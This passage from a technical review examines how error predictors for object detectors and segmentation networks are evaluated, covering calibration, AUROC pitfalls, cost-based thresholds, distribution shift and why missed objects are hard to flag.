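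IoU estimates can be far too high. *Pothole Risk Assessment with Geometrically Grounded Vision Language Models* (2026) compared SAM's masks with 126 hand-outlined potholes. SAM's estimates averaged 0.953, while the true IoU averaged 0.780. Since 96% of the masks had an IoU above 0.5 and two-thirds were above 0.75, a constant guess of 0.78 would probably have been more accurate than SAM's estimates, which would make their R² negative. Subtracting 0.17 from each estimate would correct the average, but the correlation between estimated and true IoU was 0.569, so even the best linear correction would explain only about a third of the variation in true IoU.

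### Medical images

Medical methods usually estimate overlap for a whole image or one organ in a scan, because a doctor has to accept or reject the result as a whole. The usual measure is the *Dice coefficient*, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the predicted and true areas. It equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so an IoU of 0.6 corresponds to a Dice of 0.75.

*Reverse Classification Accuracy* (Valindria et al., 2017), an early method, needs no quality labels for training. It treats the predicted segmentation as if it were correct and trains a new segmentation model on that single image. It then runs the new model on reference images with known annotations and takes the best overlap score as its estimate for the original segmentation. If the original segmentation was poor, the new model should do badly on all the reference images. The drawback is that every new image requires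 training another model.

Most later methods train one assessor in advance. *Large-Scale Label Quality Assessment for Medical Segmentation* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SegAE, which estimates the Dice score from a CT slice, a mask and the name of the organ. It doesn't use the base network's probabilities, so it can also score masks that people drew. To get training masks of varying quality, the researchers collected a segmentation network's output at ten stages of its training, from very early to finished. This gave them four million pairs of slices and masks for 142 anatomical structures.

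SegAE's estimates had a correlation of 0.902 with the true Dice, and each three-dimensional mask took only 0.06 seconds. On another dataset, where Chen and colleagues damaged the masks artificially, the correlation was 0.850 for shrunken masks and 0.775 for enlarged ones. SegAE also helped choose which scans people should correct, since correcting 20 scans that it rated worst improved a network about as much as correcting 30 random ones.

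The 0.902 comes from a test with an unusually wide range of quality. Masks from a half-trained network are often terrible, which makes them easy to recognise. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, object to such tests because artificial masks can give weight to failures that would never occur in practice. *Towards Ground-truth-free Evaluation of Any Segmentation in Medical Images* (2024) found a related effect with real predictions, where its assessor did worse on SAM's masks than on those of two medical versions of SAM, whose poor masks were easier to identify.

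Zenk and colleagues (*Medical Image Analysis*, 2025) benchmarked methods on a less demanding task, which is deciding which scans a doctor should check. This only requires ranking the scans correctly, not knowing the exact Dice. They tested both quality estimators and uncertainty measures on five collections of three-dimensional scans, including realistic changes such as different scanners. The most consistent method was simply to train several segmentation networks and average the Dice between each pair of their predictions.

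Comparing the outputs of just two networks can be enough to identify poor segmentations. In *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation*, Gupta and Singla (2026) checked the output of a YOLOv8 network against that of a second network on 1,223 colonoscopy images. They counted a Dice below 0.5 as a failure and measured how well agreement between the two masks identified failures.

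| Referee | AUROC, all images | AUROC without empty masks |
|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B0, a different architecture | 0.960 | 0.876 |
| Second YOLOv8 network, trained separately | 0.923 | 0.783 |
| MedSAM, guided by the first network's mask | 0.863 | not reported |

MedSAM did worst, although its design differs most from YOLOv8's. It searches only inside a box around the first network's mask, so its output isn't independent evidence of where the polyp is. With SegFormer-B0, agreement had a rank correlation of 0.734 with the true Dice, but Gupta and Singla don't present agreement as an estimate of the exact Dice value.

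Empty masks account for much of the success. YOLOv8 produced an empty mask for 177 of the images, all of which contained a polyp, and the second YOLOv8 network did the same for 130 of these. The two networks agreed in those 130 cases but were both wrong. Gupta and Singla's scoring rule sets the agreement to 0 whenever a mask is empty, so these cases counted as detected failures. In a real examination, where many frames contain no polyp, the same rule would flag every frame that both networks had correctly left empty.

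The same 177 images also affect the coverage results. When Gupta and Singla used the second YOLOv8 network to reject the 20% of images with the least agreement, the mean Dice of the rest rose from 0.731 to 0.861. Rejecting only the images without a mask would have raised it to about 0.855 at 86% coverage, with no need for a second network.

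## Testing an error predictor against simpler confidence scores

An error predictor needs labelled images and adds a second model to maintain, so it is worth having only if it beats a confidence score the developer already has. High published figures aren't enough to show this, because errors that are easy to detect can inflate them. Empty masks did so for the polyp networks, and worthless boxes do so for detectors.

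### Easy boxes raise AUROC and R²

Schubert and colleagues tested MetaDetect at many score thresholds. The table shows some of their results on KITTI. "Score" again means gradient boosting on the detector's score alone.

| Detector | Score threshold | AUROC, score | AUROC, MetaDetect | R², score | R², MetaDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.5 | 0.918 | 0.964 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.3 | 0.944 | 0.966 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
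| YOLOv3 | 0.1 | 0.960 | 0.972 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Faster R-CNN | 10⁻¹ | 0.958 | 0.969 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Faster R-CNN | 10⁻⁶ | 0.989 | 0.995 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Faster R-CNN | 10⁻¹² | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

MetaDetect's AUROC in the last row is 0.9993, but the score alone reaches 0.9982 on the same boxes. Faster R-CNN gives most of its worthless boxes a score extremely close to 0, so nearly any sensible ranking puts them last. MetaDetect reduces the wrongly ordered pairs from 18 to 7 in 10,000, but most of those pairs probably contain a box that no application would use. At a threshold of 0.1, which is closer to normal use, the wrongly ordered pairs fall from 420 to 306 in 10,000.

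For YOLOv3, as the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.1, MetaDetect's AUROC rises from 0.964 to 0.972, but its AUROC lead over the score shrinks from 0.045 to 0.012. Its R² rises from 0.45 to 0.78, while its lead in R² stays between 0.05 and 0.06.

Adding worthless boxes raises R² because they increase the variation in true IoU. Suppose a detector keeps 100 good boxes whose true IoU averages 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and a meta regressor has a typical error of 0.11. R² is then 1 − 0.11²/0.15², or 0.46. If the developer lowers the score threshold, adding 100 boxes with an IoU of 0 for which the regressor predicts 0.05, the average squared error falls to 0.0073 and the variance of the true IoU rises to 0.152. R² rises to 0.95, although the estimates for the original 100 boxes are no better than before.

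With 900 worthless boxes instead of 100, R² falls back to 0.93, because the true IoU is nearly always 0 and so varies less. This may also explain why the R² for Faster R-CNN falls from 0.92 to 0.88 between the last two thresholds in the table.

### A higher AUROC can leave more errors

Comparing both methods on the same boxes removes this problem, but AUROC can still be higher for the less useful method. It depends on the whole ranking, while a user who rejects the least trusted predictions only needs the errors to be at the bottom. In an invented example, error predictors A and B rank the same ten segments, seven true (T) and three false (F).

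| | Most trusted to least trusted | AUROC | False segments among the top 8 | False segments among the top 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | T T T T T T F F F T | 0.86 | 2 | 0 |
| B | F T T T T T T T F F | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

B places one false segment above all seven true ones, so it ranks a third of the 21 pairs wrongly. But if the user rejects two segments, B removes two false ones and A removes only one. If the user rejects four, A is better, so neither predictor is best at every coverage.

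Kang and colleagues looked for such disagreements in three segmentation networks: SegFormer-B0, DeepLabV3 and OCRNet. They trained error predictors on 300 Cityscapes images and tested them on 200 others. They also tested them on two sets of about 400 images from ACDC, a dataset of street scenes in conditions such as fog, rain, snow and darkness. They cross-validated the predictors on the 300 training images as well, which makes four image sets per network and twelve comparisons in total. In each image they rejected the least trusted 10% of the segments and counted the failures among the rest, meaning segments with no overlap.

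They compared three ways of ranking the segments:

- the failure probability from an adapted version of MetaSeg
- the failure probability from a *reference model*, a logistic regression that uses 18 numbers describing a segment's size, shape and class probabilities, plus its predicted class
- the entropy of the reference model's failure probability.

The table shows the results for the 200 Cityscapes test images.

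| Base network | AUROC, MetaSeg | AUROC, reference model | Failures kept, MetaSeg | Failures kept, reference model | Failures kept, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B0 | 0.736 | 0.812 | 37.1% | 36.0% | 38.9% |
| DeepLabV3 | 0.842 | 0.838 | 24.7% | 24.5% | 26.4% |
| OCRNet | 0.838 | 0.839 | 27.2% | 26.7% | 28.8% |

For DeepLabV3, MetaSeg has the higher AUROC but leaves more failures among the kept segments, 24.71% compared with 24.46%. The difference is about one more failed segment in every five images, and its 95% interval, from 0.004 to 0.475 percentage points, barely excludes zero.

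The AUROC and the share of kept failures can also disagree for reasons other than the shape of the ranking, which is the cause for A and B. The AUROC pools the segments of all images, so a predictor can raise it just by assigning higher error scores to segments from hard images. The share of kept failures depends only on the order within each image and weights every image equally.

MetaSeg left fewer failures than entropy in all twelve comparisons, by 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points. But entropy is a weak baseline for this task, because it is highest at a failure probability of 0.5 and falls towards 0 and 1. A segment with a failure probability of 0.95 has the same entropy as one with 0.05, so ranking by entropy keeps segments that are almost certainly wrong.

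MetaSeg left more failures than the reference model's own probability in ten of twelve comparisons, and the other two were too close to call. These results don't show that a raw softmax probability is as good as MetaSeg, because the reference model is also a trained error predictor. It learned from the same images as MetaSeg, and most of its inputs are similar.

Much of MetaSeg's deficit comes from tiny segments that have no interior. Kang and colleagues trained MetaSeg only on segments with an interior. A segment without one gets an average interior dispersion of 0, the same as a perfectly certain interior, so MetaSeg may rate it too highly. When these segments are excluded from the test, MetaSeg's AUROC for SegFormer-B0 rises from 0.736 to 0.805, about the same as the reference model's 0.804. MetaSeg then leaves more failures in five of the twelve comparisons, and the other seven are undecided.

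A ranking can also let through more failures if it optimises for something other than removing them. Kang and colleagues tried one that aims to keep segments with accurate failure probabilities, as measured by the logarithmic loss that logistic regression minimises. For DeepLabV3, it lowered the average loss among the kept segments from 0.426 to 0.417, but raised the share of failures from 24.7% to 26.5%. A failed segment with a predicted failure probability of 0.99 has a loss of only 0.01, so this ranking tends to keep it.

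A developer who already has an error predictor may gain more from retraining it than from adding another. When Kang and colleagues gave more flexible models all 37 inputs of the reference model, the logarithmic loss was 0.004 to 0.012 lower than for models that received only the reference model's probability. This held for all three networks, but they tested it only on Cityscapes.

### Calibration

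An error predictor is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the actual frequencies. For example, about 80% of the boxes with a predicted probability near 0.8 should be true positives. Calibration is separate from ranking, which AUROC measures. Halving every probability leaves the AUROC unchanged but ruins the calibration.

To measure it, Riedlinger and colleagues sorted boxes into ten bins by confidence and computed the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct boxes. The *maximum calibration error* is the largest gap, and the *average calibration error* is the plain mean of the gaps. The *expected calibration error* weights each gap by the number of boxes:

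ECE = Σᵢ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) |*a*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|

where *n*ᵢ is the number of boxes in bin *i*, *N* the total number of boxes, *a*ᵢ the share of correct boxes in the bin and *c*ᵢ their average confidence. (The formula in the 2021 preprint divides by the size of the bin instead of multiplying by it.) The table shows the errors for YOLOv3 on KITTI. Apart from the score, each row is a meta classifier with the features named.

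| Confidence | Maximum error | Average error | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.348 | 0.227 | 0.068 |
| Dropout, 30 runs | 0.040 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| MetaDetect | 0.078 | 0.028 | 0.011 |
| Gradients | 0.086 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| Gradients and MetaDetect | 0.095 | 0.043 | 0.014 |

YOLOv3's score greatly underestimates how often its boxes are correct here. All the meta classifiers are better calibrated, although their calibration error grows slightly with the number of features. Riedlinger and colleagues attribute this growth to overfitting.

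The expected error can be small even when some scores are far off. For Faster R-CNN on Pascal VOC, the score has an expected error of only 0.016 but a maximum error of 0.534. This is probably because most of the boxes are worthless and have roughly accurate scores near 0, so they outnumber the boxes with misleading scores.

The comparison also favours the meta classifiers because they were trained on labelled boxes, while the score was not adjusted using them. A fairer baseline is the score recalibrated on the same boxes. *Platt scaling* recalibrates it by fitting a logistic curve, and *isotonic regression* by fitting a step function that never decreases. If 300 labelled boxes have a score near 0.5 and 240 of them are correct, the recalibrated value is about 0.8.

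Both methods keep the boxes in the same order, apart from ties, so they hardly change the AUROC. If a meta classifier is better calibrated than the raw score but ranks boxes no better, recalibrating the raw score would give the same benefit with far less effort.

Such simple methods are hard to beat. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of detecting tiny people in infrared drone images, cites a comparison by Kuzucu and colleagues on COCO. In it, the calibration error of isotonic regression was more than 7 points lower than that of Cal-DETR, a detector trained to be calibrated. Kuzucu and colleagues also criticised the usual practice of reporting calibration error next to average precision, because the two measures may cover different sets of boxes, the result depends on the score threshold, and missed objects don't count.

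Calibration measurements are also only as meaningful as the labels they use. If a person is 6 pixels wide in the image, a box shifted 3 pixels to the right has an IoU of 0.33 and counts as false. For a person 40 pixels wide, the same shift leaves an IoU of 0.86. *Correctness Metric Matters* therefore replaces IoU with a measure that depends less on size. The missing annotations found by Penquitt and colleagues also distort calibration.

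The choice of boxes matters as much for calibration as for AUROC. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*, Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2024) evaluated Faster R-CNN on COCO before and after applying the score threshold and NMS. The *Brier score*, the average squared distance between the predicted class probabilities and the truth, was 0.213 before filtering and 0.364 after (lower is better). In a small test with only giraffes and elephants, the detector's probabilities for the two animals were too low before filtering and too high after.

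Part of the difference may again come from easy cases, since the unfiltered output contains many boxes on plain background. Huseljic and colleagues also changed the matching rule. They let several boxes match the same object before filtering but only one afterwards, so duplicates count as errors only in the filtered output.

*CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark of recalibration methods for classifiers, warns that the expected calibration error is sensitive to design choices such as the number of bins. Two papers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same method. The benchmark instead compares methods by *proper scores*, such as the Brier score and the logarithmic loss, which are best on average when the predicted probability is the true one. These two scores reward good ranking as well as good calibration, so a method can't improve its result by giving every box the same average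 probability.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

With calibrated probabilities, a developer who knows what each error costs can calculate the threshold. Let *C*(false) be the cost of keeping a false box and *C*(lost) the cost of removing a correct one. If a box is correct with probability *p*, keeping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*(false), and removing it has an expected cost of *p* × *C*(lost). Keeping the box is cheaper if

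*p* > *C*(false) / (*C*(false) + *C*(lost))

The threshold is 0.5 if removing a correct box is as bad as keeping a wrong one, and 0.1 if it is nine times as bad. This rule can fail when the score is uncalibrated. For example, if boxes with a score of 0.08 are correct 30% of the time, a threshold of 0.1 removes them even though the developer should keep them.

Costs are often hard to state in numbers. Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*, use a budget instead, such as "lose at most 5% of the correct boxes". Their method has four steps:

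1. Use labelled validation images to sort the detector's boxes into correct and false ones.
2. Compute an uncertainty for each box, as a weighted sum of the entropy of its class probabilities and the uncertainty of its position. The detector learns to predict the position uncertainty, which the method then calibrates and divides by the size of the box.
3. Find the threshold that keeps 95% of the correct boxes, and count the false boxes that it removes.
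4. Repeat this with other weights, and choose the ones that remove the most false boxes.

A developer who worries more about false boxes can instead fix the share of them to remove, for example at 95%, and lose as few correct boxes as possible.

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues tested the method with the detector EfficientDet-D0 on KITTI, BDD100K (driving scenes in varied weather and light) and CODA (unusual road situations). They also added a dropout estimate of the position uncertainty, but it received a weight of almost zero. The table shows the share of false boxes removed when 95% of the correct boxes stay, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.75.

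| Dataset | Equal weights | Chosen weights |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 68% | 72% |
| BDD100K | 32% | 38% |
| CODA | 41% | 46% |

Calibrating the uncertainties and dividing by box size mattered far more than the weights. Without these steps, the share was at most 15% on KITTI and 2% on BDD100K. The results may be slightly optimistic, because Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues appear to have chosen the weights and thresholds on the same images they used for evaluation.

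Limiting the percentage of correct boxes lost can still allow a poor trade-off. On KITTI, where almost all of the detector's boxes are correct, the method removes about 70 of every 1,000 boxes. Based on the published shares, roughly 48 of these are correct and 22 are false. The threshold therefore helps only if a false box does more than twice as much harm as the loss of a correct one. In driving, where missing a pedestrian is usually worse than a false detection, it would do more harm than good. The trade-off is much better on BDD100K, where the method removes about 180 of every 1,000 boxes, roughly 150 false and 30 correct.

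Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues derive a condition for this. The F1 score, which combines the share of boxes that are correct with the share of objects found, doesn't fall as long as

(share of correct boxes lost) × (correct + false + missed) ≤ (share of false boxes removed) × (false)

where the words in the last two brackets stand for the numbers before the threshold. With the 5% budget, KITTI met their requirements only when a correct box needed an IoU of at least about 0.8, so that many more boxes counted as false. BDD100K already met them below 0.5.

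When Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues raised the share of correct boxes to keep from 95% to 98%, they removed about half as many false boxes on all three datasets. The uncertainties of correct and false boxes overlap, so keeping the last few correct boxes means also keeping many false ones.

The best confidence measure can depend on how heavily each type of error is weighted. Riedlinger and colleagues counted false boxes and missed pedestrians for YOLOv3 on 2,000 KITTI images with 1,152 pedestrians. When both errors counted equally, the detector's own confidence score did best, with about 350 errors, and the meta classifiers came close. When the detector could miss at most 50 pedestrians, the score produced about 1,200 false boxes. A meta classifier with dropout or gradient features produced 600 to 700, and one that combined both with MetaDetect produced about 450. They had to vary the score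 threshold in steps of 0.0001 to find the best one, because many pedestrian boxes had scores between 0.0001 and 0.0005.

### When the weather, camera or city changes

All these thresholds and probabilities come from one set of labelled images, and they can fit another set badly. Kang and colleagues show this by training the error predictors on Cityscapes and applying them unchanged to ACDC. The table compares results on the 200 Cityscapes test images with those on the final 400 ACDC images. For reference, a predictor that gives every segment a failure probability of 0.5 has a logarithmic loss of 0.693.

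| Base network | Error predictor | AUROC, Cityscapes | AUROC, ACDC | Logarithmic loss, Cityscapes | Logarithmic loss, ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B0 | MetaSeg | 0.736 | 0.697 | 0.593 | 0.688 |
| SegFormer-B0 | Reference model | 0.812 | 0.740 | 0.512 | 0.595 |
| DeepLabV3 | MetaSeg | 0.842 | 0.707 | 0.455 | 0.633 |
| DeepLabV3 | Reference model | 0.838 | 0.744 | 0.446 | 0.559 |
| OCRNet | MetaSeg | 0.838 | 0.754 | 0.449 | 0.577 |
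| OCRNet | Reference model | 0.839 | 0.788 | 0.453 | 0.533 |

With DeepLabV3, the share of pairs that MetaSeg orders wrongly rises from 16% on Cityscapes to 29% on ACDC. With SegFormer-B0, its probabilities on ACDC are hardly better than a constant guess of 0.5. For DeepLabV3, MetaSeg's AUROC is 0.004 higher than the other predictor's on Cityscapes but 0.036 lower on ACDC, so a developer who chose MetaSeg by its AUROC on Cityscapes would have picked the worse predictor for bad weather. ACDC is a separate collection of images, so it's unclear from these results how much of the decline is due to weather and how much to a different camera or place.

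The base networks also make many more errors on ACDC. After MetaSeg rejected 10% of DeepLabV3's segments, 57.2% of the remaining segments were failures, compared with 24.7% on Cityscapes. No error predictor could have lowered this rate much at 90% coverage. If 60 of 100 segments are wrong and a perfect ranking removes ten of the wrong ones, 50 of the remaining 90 are still wrong, or 56%.

More frequent errors also make the predicted failure probabilities too low, for the same reason that balanced training data distorts them. Suppose 25% of the segments fail in the training images and 58% in the new ones, but true and false segments look the same as before. Of the segments with a predicted failure probability of 0.30, 64% would then fail. A developer can correct the probabilities with a rough estimate of the new failure rate, but this correction can't restore the AUROC.

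A detector's calibration can get worse on new images for some classes but not for others. Huseljic and colleagues applied detectors trained on COCO to photographs from another collection, Open Images. For ten traffic classes, the calibration error of the most probable class rose from 0.036 to 0.067 for DETR and from 0.057 to 0.135 for Faster R-CNN. For giraffes and elephants, it stayed at 0.019 for DETR and fell from 0.061 to 0.058 for Faster R-CNN. The researchers suspect that the animals were easier to detect in the new photographs because they were about 50% larger and there were fewer per image.

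Recalibration on the original data can still help when conditions change. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found that it reduced overconfidence under changed conditions in detectors that predict three-dimensional boxes. In almost all cases, class probabilities improved further when the recalibration also accounted for how densely the original data covered similar inputs. An unusual input can then get a lower confidence even if the detector's score is high.

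A change in the task can harm calibration as much as a change in the images. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) used detectors to estimate the probability that a region of the image contains no object. Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002 for regions of one fixed size, but for other sizes the error was about as high as without recalibration. By analogy, a meta classifier calibrated mostly on large, nearby pedestrians may give poor probabilities for distant ones.

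The CODA result of Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. They trained the detector on BDD100K but used CODA's own labels to choose the threshold that keeps 95% of the correct boxes. The 46% measures how well the uncertainties separate correct from false boxes in unusual situations. A threshold chosen on BDD100K might keep far more or far fewer than 95% of CODA's correct boxes.

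### The checks in order

A developer can test an error predictor in the following order, starting with the checks that take the least effort. If the predictor fails one check, the later ones may be unnecessary.

1. **Fix the pool of predictions.** Use the score threshold and matching rule of the intended application, and report how many predictions are false. Test tiny segments and small boxes separately.
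2. **Train the opponents on the same labels.** For boxes, recalibrate the detector's score. For segments, fit a logistic regression to the average class probabilities, the size and the predicted class.
3. **Count the errors that remain at the intended coverage.** Do this within each image, and resample whole images to see whether the difference could be chance. Counts of final results are the easiest to interpret, such as the people found and unmatched boxes that Zhou and Jia reported for CrowdHuman.
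4. **Check the probabilities on new images.** Plot the gap for each confidence bin, and compare the Brier score or logarithmic loss with that of the recalibrated score. A developer who only needs a ranking can skip this.
5. **Set the threshold on validation images and test it on others.** Count how many correct predictions it removes for every false one, and compare this ratio with the costs.
6. **Repeat checks 3 to 5 under other conditions.** Keep the error predictor and the threshold unchanged, and use labelled images from the weather, cameras and cities that the system will encounter.

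## Why missed objects are harder to flag than false detections

An error predictor can pass all six checks and still give no warning when the detector misses a pedestrian. Missed objects are hard to flag for four reasons. There is no output to rate, the object could be almost anywhere in the image, the predictor must rely on the same features that failed to reveal the object, and in a segmentation map the object's pixels become part of a larger segment. Researchers can measure how much each of these matters by using annotated images to locate missed objects and examining what the network computed there.

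### Misses with and without a box nearby

Even with the annotations, there is no obvious score to give a missed object. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) measures how much each type of error lowers a detector's average precision by correcting all errors of that type and recomputing it. A wrong class or a badly placed box is easy to correct. Correcting a missed object would mean adding a box, and the result would depend on that box's score, so *TIDE* removes missed objects from the annotations instead.

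TIDE sorts errors into six types, using IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.1.

| Type | What happened |
|---|---|
| Classification | A box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class |
| Localisation | A box has an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of the right class |
| Both | A box has an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of another class |
| Duplicate | A box fits an object that a higher-scoring box already matches |
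| Background | A box has an IoU of at most 0.1 with every object |
| Missed | The detector found no match for an object, and no classification or localisation error explains it |

A detector can therefore miss an object and still output a box on or near it. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) sorted the objects that two detectors missed on COCO into these types. The "missed" type made up 47% of the misses for Faster R-CNN and 52% for RetinaNet. Another 42% and 40%, respectively, had a badly placed box nearby, and the rest had a well-placed box with the wrong class.

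So only about half of the missed objects leave an error predictor with no box to rate. For the others, it can rate the nearby box, although some of these boxes barely touch the object. The result depends on how the developer uses the rating. If the system deletes every box that a meta classifier rates as false, it also deletes the badly placed box on the man at the kerb in the street scene, which is the detector's only output for him. A good meta regressor would give that box a higher estimate than a box on an empty wall.

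### Five ways to lose an object

TIDE examines only the final boxes. Miller and colleagues also traced each missed object to the step at which the detector lost it. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet both start from *anchors*, preset boxes of various sizes and shapes that cover the image in a dense grid. Faster R-CNN picks 1,000 of them as region proposals, while RetinaNet treats every anchor as a proposal. Each detector then adjusts the edges of each proposal, gives it a score for every class, drops low-scoring boxes and applies NMS.

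For each missed object, the algorithm works backwards through these steps:

1. Look for adjusted boxes that have an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object. If there are none, go to step 5.
2. If one of these boxes has a score of at least 0.3 for the correct class, the detector had found the object, but NMS deleted the box. Miller and colleagues call this a *classifier calibration* failure, because a worse box had a higher score.
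3. Otherwise, if one of the boxes has a score of at least 0.3 for another class, the failure is *interclass classification*.
4. Otherwise, it is *background classification*.
5. Check the proposals before adjustment. If one of them had an IoU of at least 0.5, the adjustment moved it off the object, which is a *regressor* failure. If none did, it is a *proposal process* failure.

Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the 36,335 objects in COCO's validation images, and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. (Another table in the paper gives 30.0% for Faster R-CNN.) The misses divide as follows:

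| Failure | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Background classification | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Proposal process | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Interclass classification | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Classifier calibration | 7.1% | 6.6% |
| Regressor | 2.5% | 0.1% |

"Background classification" means only that no class reached a score of 0.3, so it includes a well-placed box with a score of 0.29 for "person". The boy behind the van, whose candidate box had a score of 0.2, would also fall into this category if the box fits him. The percentages don't show how far below 0.3 the scores were, which matters for recovering these boxes.

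The other names can also mislead. In the street scene, NMS deleted a good box for one of the two friends because they stood close together. That miss would count as a calibration failure, although the scores were not really at fault. Similarly, a motorcycle's detection may overlap the rider by more than 0.5. If the detector misses the rider, the algorithm reports a wrong class, even if the detector never confused the two.

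The algorithm shows that most misses TIDE labels as localisation errors came from the classifier, not from the part of the detector that adjusts the boxes. Suppose one candidate box covers the upper 75% of the man at the kerb and another, equally wide, covers only the upper 40%. Their IoU is 0.40/0.75, or 0.53, so NMS keeps only the one with the higher score. If the smaller box scores higher, TIDE reports a localisation error, although the detector had also computed a good box.

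Out of 1,000 objects, Faster R-CNN misses 288 but has a well-placed box for 223 of them (77.5%). RetinaNet misses 327 but has a well-placed box for 307 (94%). An error predictor can rate these boxes like any others if it runs before the score threshold and NMS, so much of the search for missed objects becomes a box-scoring problem. Zhou and Jia found more people in crowds by rescoring candidates before NMS. The other 65 objects missed by Faster R-CNN and 20 missed by RetinaNet have no well-placed box to rescore.

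The proportions depend on the images. In iCubWorld, where a person rotates household objects in front of a humanoid robot, confusion with another class accounts for about 56% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 64% of RetinaNet's. In pictures from robots exploring underground, 83% and 95% of their misses, respectively, are objects classified as background. Both detectors predate NMS-free detectors, and Miller and colleagues leave transformer detectors to future work.

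Miller and colleagues suggest using region proposals to warn of missed objects, because the proposal step worked reliably in all of Faster R-CNN's background failures. This is partly true by definition, since a miss counts as a background failure only if a well-placed box exists, and every such box comes from one of the 1,000 proposals. COCO has about seven annotated objects per image, so most proposals are duplicates or contain no annotated object. A proposal is therefore weak evidence of an object, and the warnings can work only if missed objects get clearly higher proposal scores than plain background does.

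### The number of places to check

RetinaNet has 163,206 anchors for a 640 by 480 pixel image. If a test for missed objects were wrong on 0.1% of them, it would raise about 163 false alarms per image. Neighbouring anchors overlap heavily, so these alarms would cluster in fewer places.

Even so, the imbalance remains severe. RetinaNet misses an average of 2.4 objects per COCO image. If each anchor is tested separately, a test that finds every missed object can wrongly flag only about one anchor in 68,000 if half of its alarms are to be correct. Predicting false positives is much easier. An error predictor that rates ten final boxes per image and wrongly flags 10% of them raises one false alarm per image.

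Faster R-CNN narrows the search to only 1,000 proposals, so the same 0.1% false-alarm rate would give just one false alarm. But out of 1,000 objects, Faster R-CNN misses 58 because it selects no proposal for them, compared with 19 for RetinaNet.

In *SparseVoxelDet*, Sadoun, Sharif and Banad (2026) tested a drone detector on 103,672 frames with 121,982 annotated drones. They used an *event camera*, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of full pictures.

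| Score threshold | Drones found | Boxes that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 87.5% | 85.4% |
| 0.10 | 91.5% | 65.1% |

By these percentages, the lower threshold finds about 4,800 more drones but adds about 41,500 false boxes, between eight and nine for every extra drone. So the score alone is a poor way to pick out the missed drones, even though most of them have a candidate box. Some false boxes in such a test can be real objects that the annotators overlooked, as Penquitt and colleagues found in other datasets.

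A developer can avoid searching each frame for missed objects by predicting only whether the frame contains one, not where it is. *LFA* (2026), a method for detectors in automated driving, labels a whole frame as an error if the detector missed any object in it, so each frame needs only one decision.

### What the features still contain

If the network's features contain no information about an object, no error predictor that relies on those features can find it. To measure how often this happens, Sadoun and colleagues assigned one cause to each of the 15,215 misses their detector made at a threshold of 0.25.

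| Cause | Misses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Well-placed box, but its score was too low | 10,285 | 67.6% |
| High enough score, but an IoU below 0.5 | 3,304 | 21.7% |
| NMS deleted the box | 1,319 | 8.7% |
| No overlapping box at all | 302 | 2.0% |
| A sufficient box lost to a higher-scoring one | 5 | below 0.1% |

Only 2% of the missed drones produced no response, but any overlapping candidate with a score above 0.001 counted as a response, even if it only touched the edge of the drone. The 2% is therefore not comparable with the 20% of Faster R-CNN's misses that had no proposal, because a proposal needed an IoU of 0.5 to count.

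In all 302 cases where the detector gave no response, the camera had recorded no events inside the drone's box. For comparison, the boxes of 302 drones that the detector found each contained at least 14 active pixels, with a median of 232. Without any events from the missed drone, no error predictor could have justifiably flagged the miss from that frame alone. The neighbouring frames contained events in 136 of the 302 boxes, so a method that uses several frames might find some of these drones. The other 166 boxes were empty in the neighbouring frames too.

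The detector's design may have contributed to this clear result, since it computes boxes only at positions it reaches from recorded events. An ordinary camera also differs in recording a value for every pixel, so a pedestrian in dark clothes at night can be practically invisible without there being an empty box to show it.

The finding that most missed objects leave a weak response agrees with the COCO results and probably holds for many detectors, but the exact figure of 2% probably doesn't apply elsewhere. The test had a single class and one or two drones in every frame, and the share of drones found ranged from 52% to 99% between recordings. Because every frame contained a drone, the test also doesn't measure how many false alarms a more sensitive system would raise in an empty sky.

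A weak score doesn't necessarily mean that the detector's features are weak. When Nakaya and colleagues added a detector's internal features to an error predictor that already used its outputs, the predictor became better at recognising boxes on background, duplicates and badly placed boxes in all 16 test conditions, but better at recognising wrong classes in only two. The features therefore contained information about some errors that the outputs lacked. These errors all involve boxes the detector produced, so the result is only indirect evidence that features could also reveal missed objects.

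Better features alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Miller and colleagues gave Faster R-CNN a stronger network for extracting features, and its miss rate on COCO fell only from 30.0% to 27.6%. The share of misses that it classified as background barely changed, from 58.2% to 58.9%.

### Objects inside a larger segment

In a segmentation map, a missed object's pixels still get a label, but as part of another segment. Suppose a network labels all 400 pixels of a distant pedestrian as road, in a road segment of 200,000 pixels. If the pedestrian's pixels have an entropy of 0.6, they contribute only 400 × 0.6/200,000, or 0.0012, to the segment's average entropy, which would hardly change MetaSeg's prediction for the segment.

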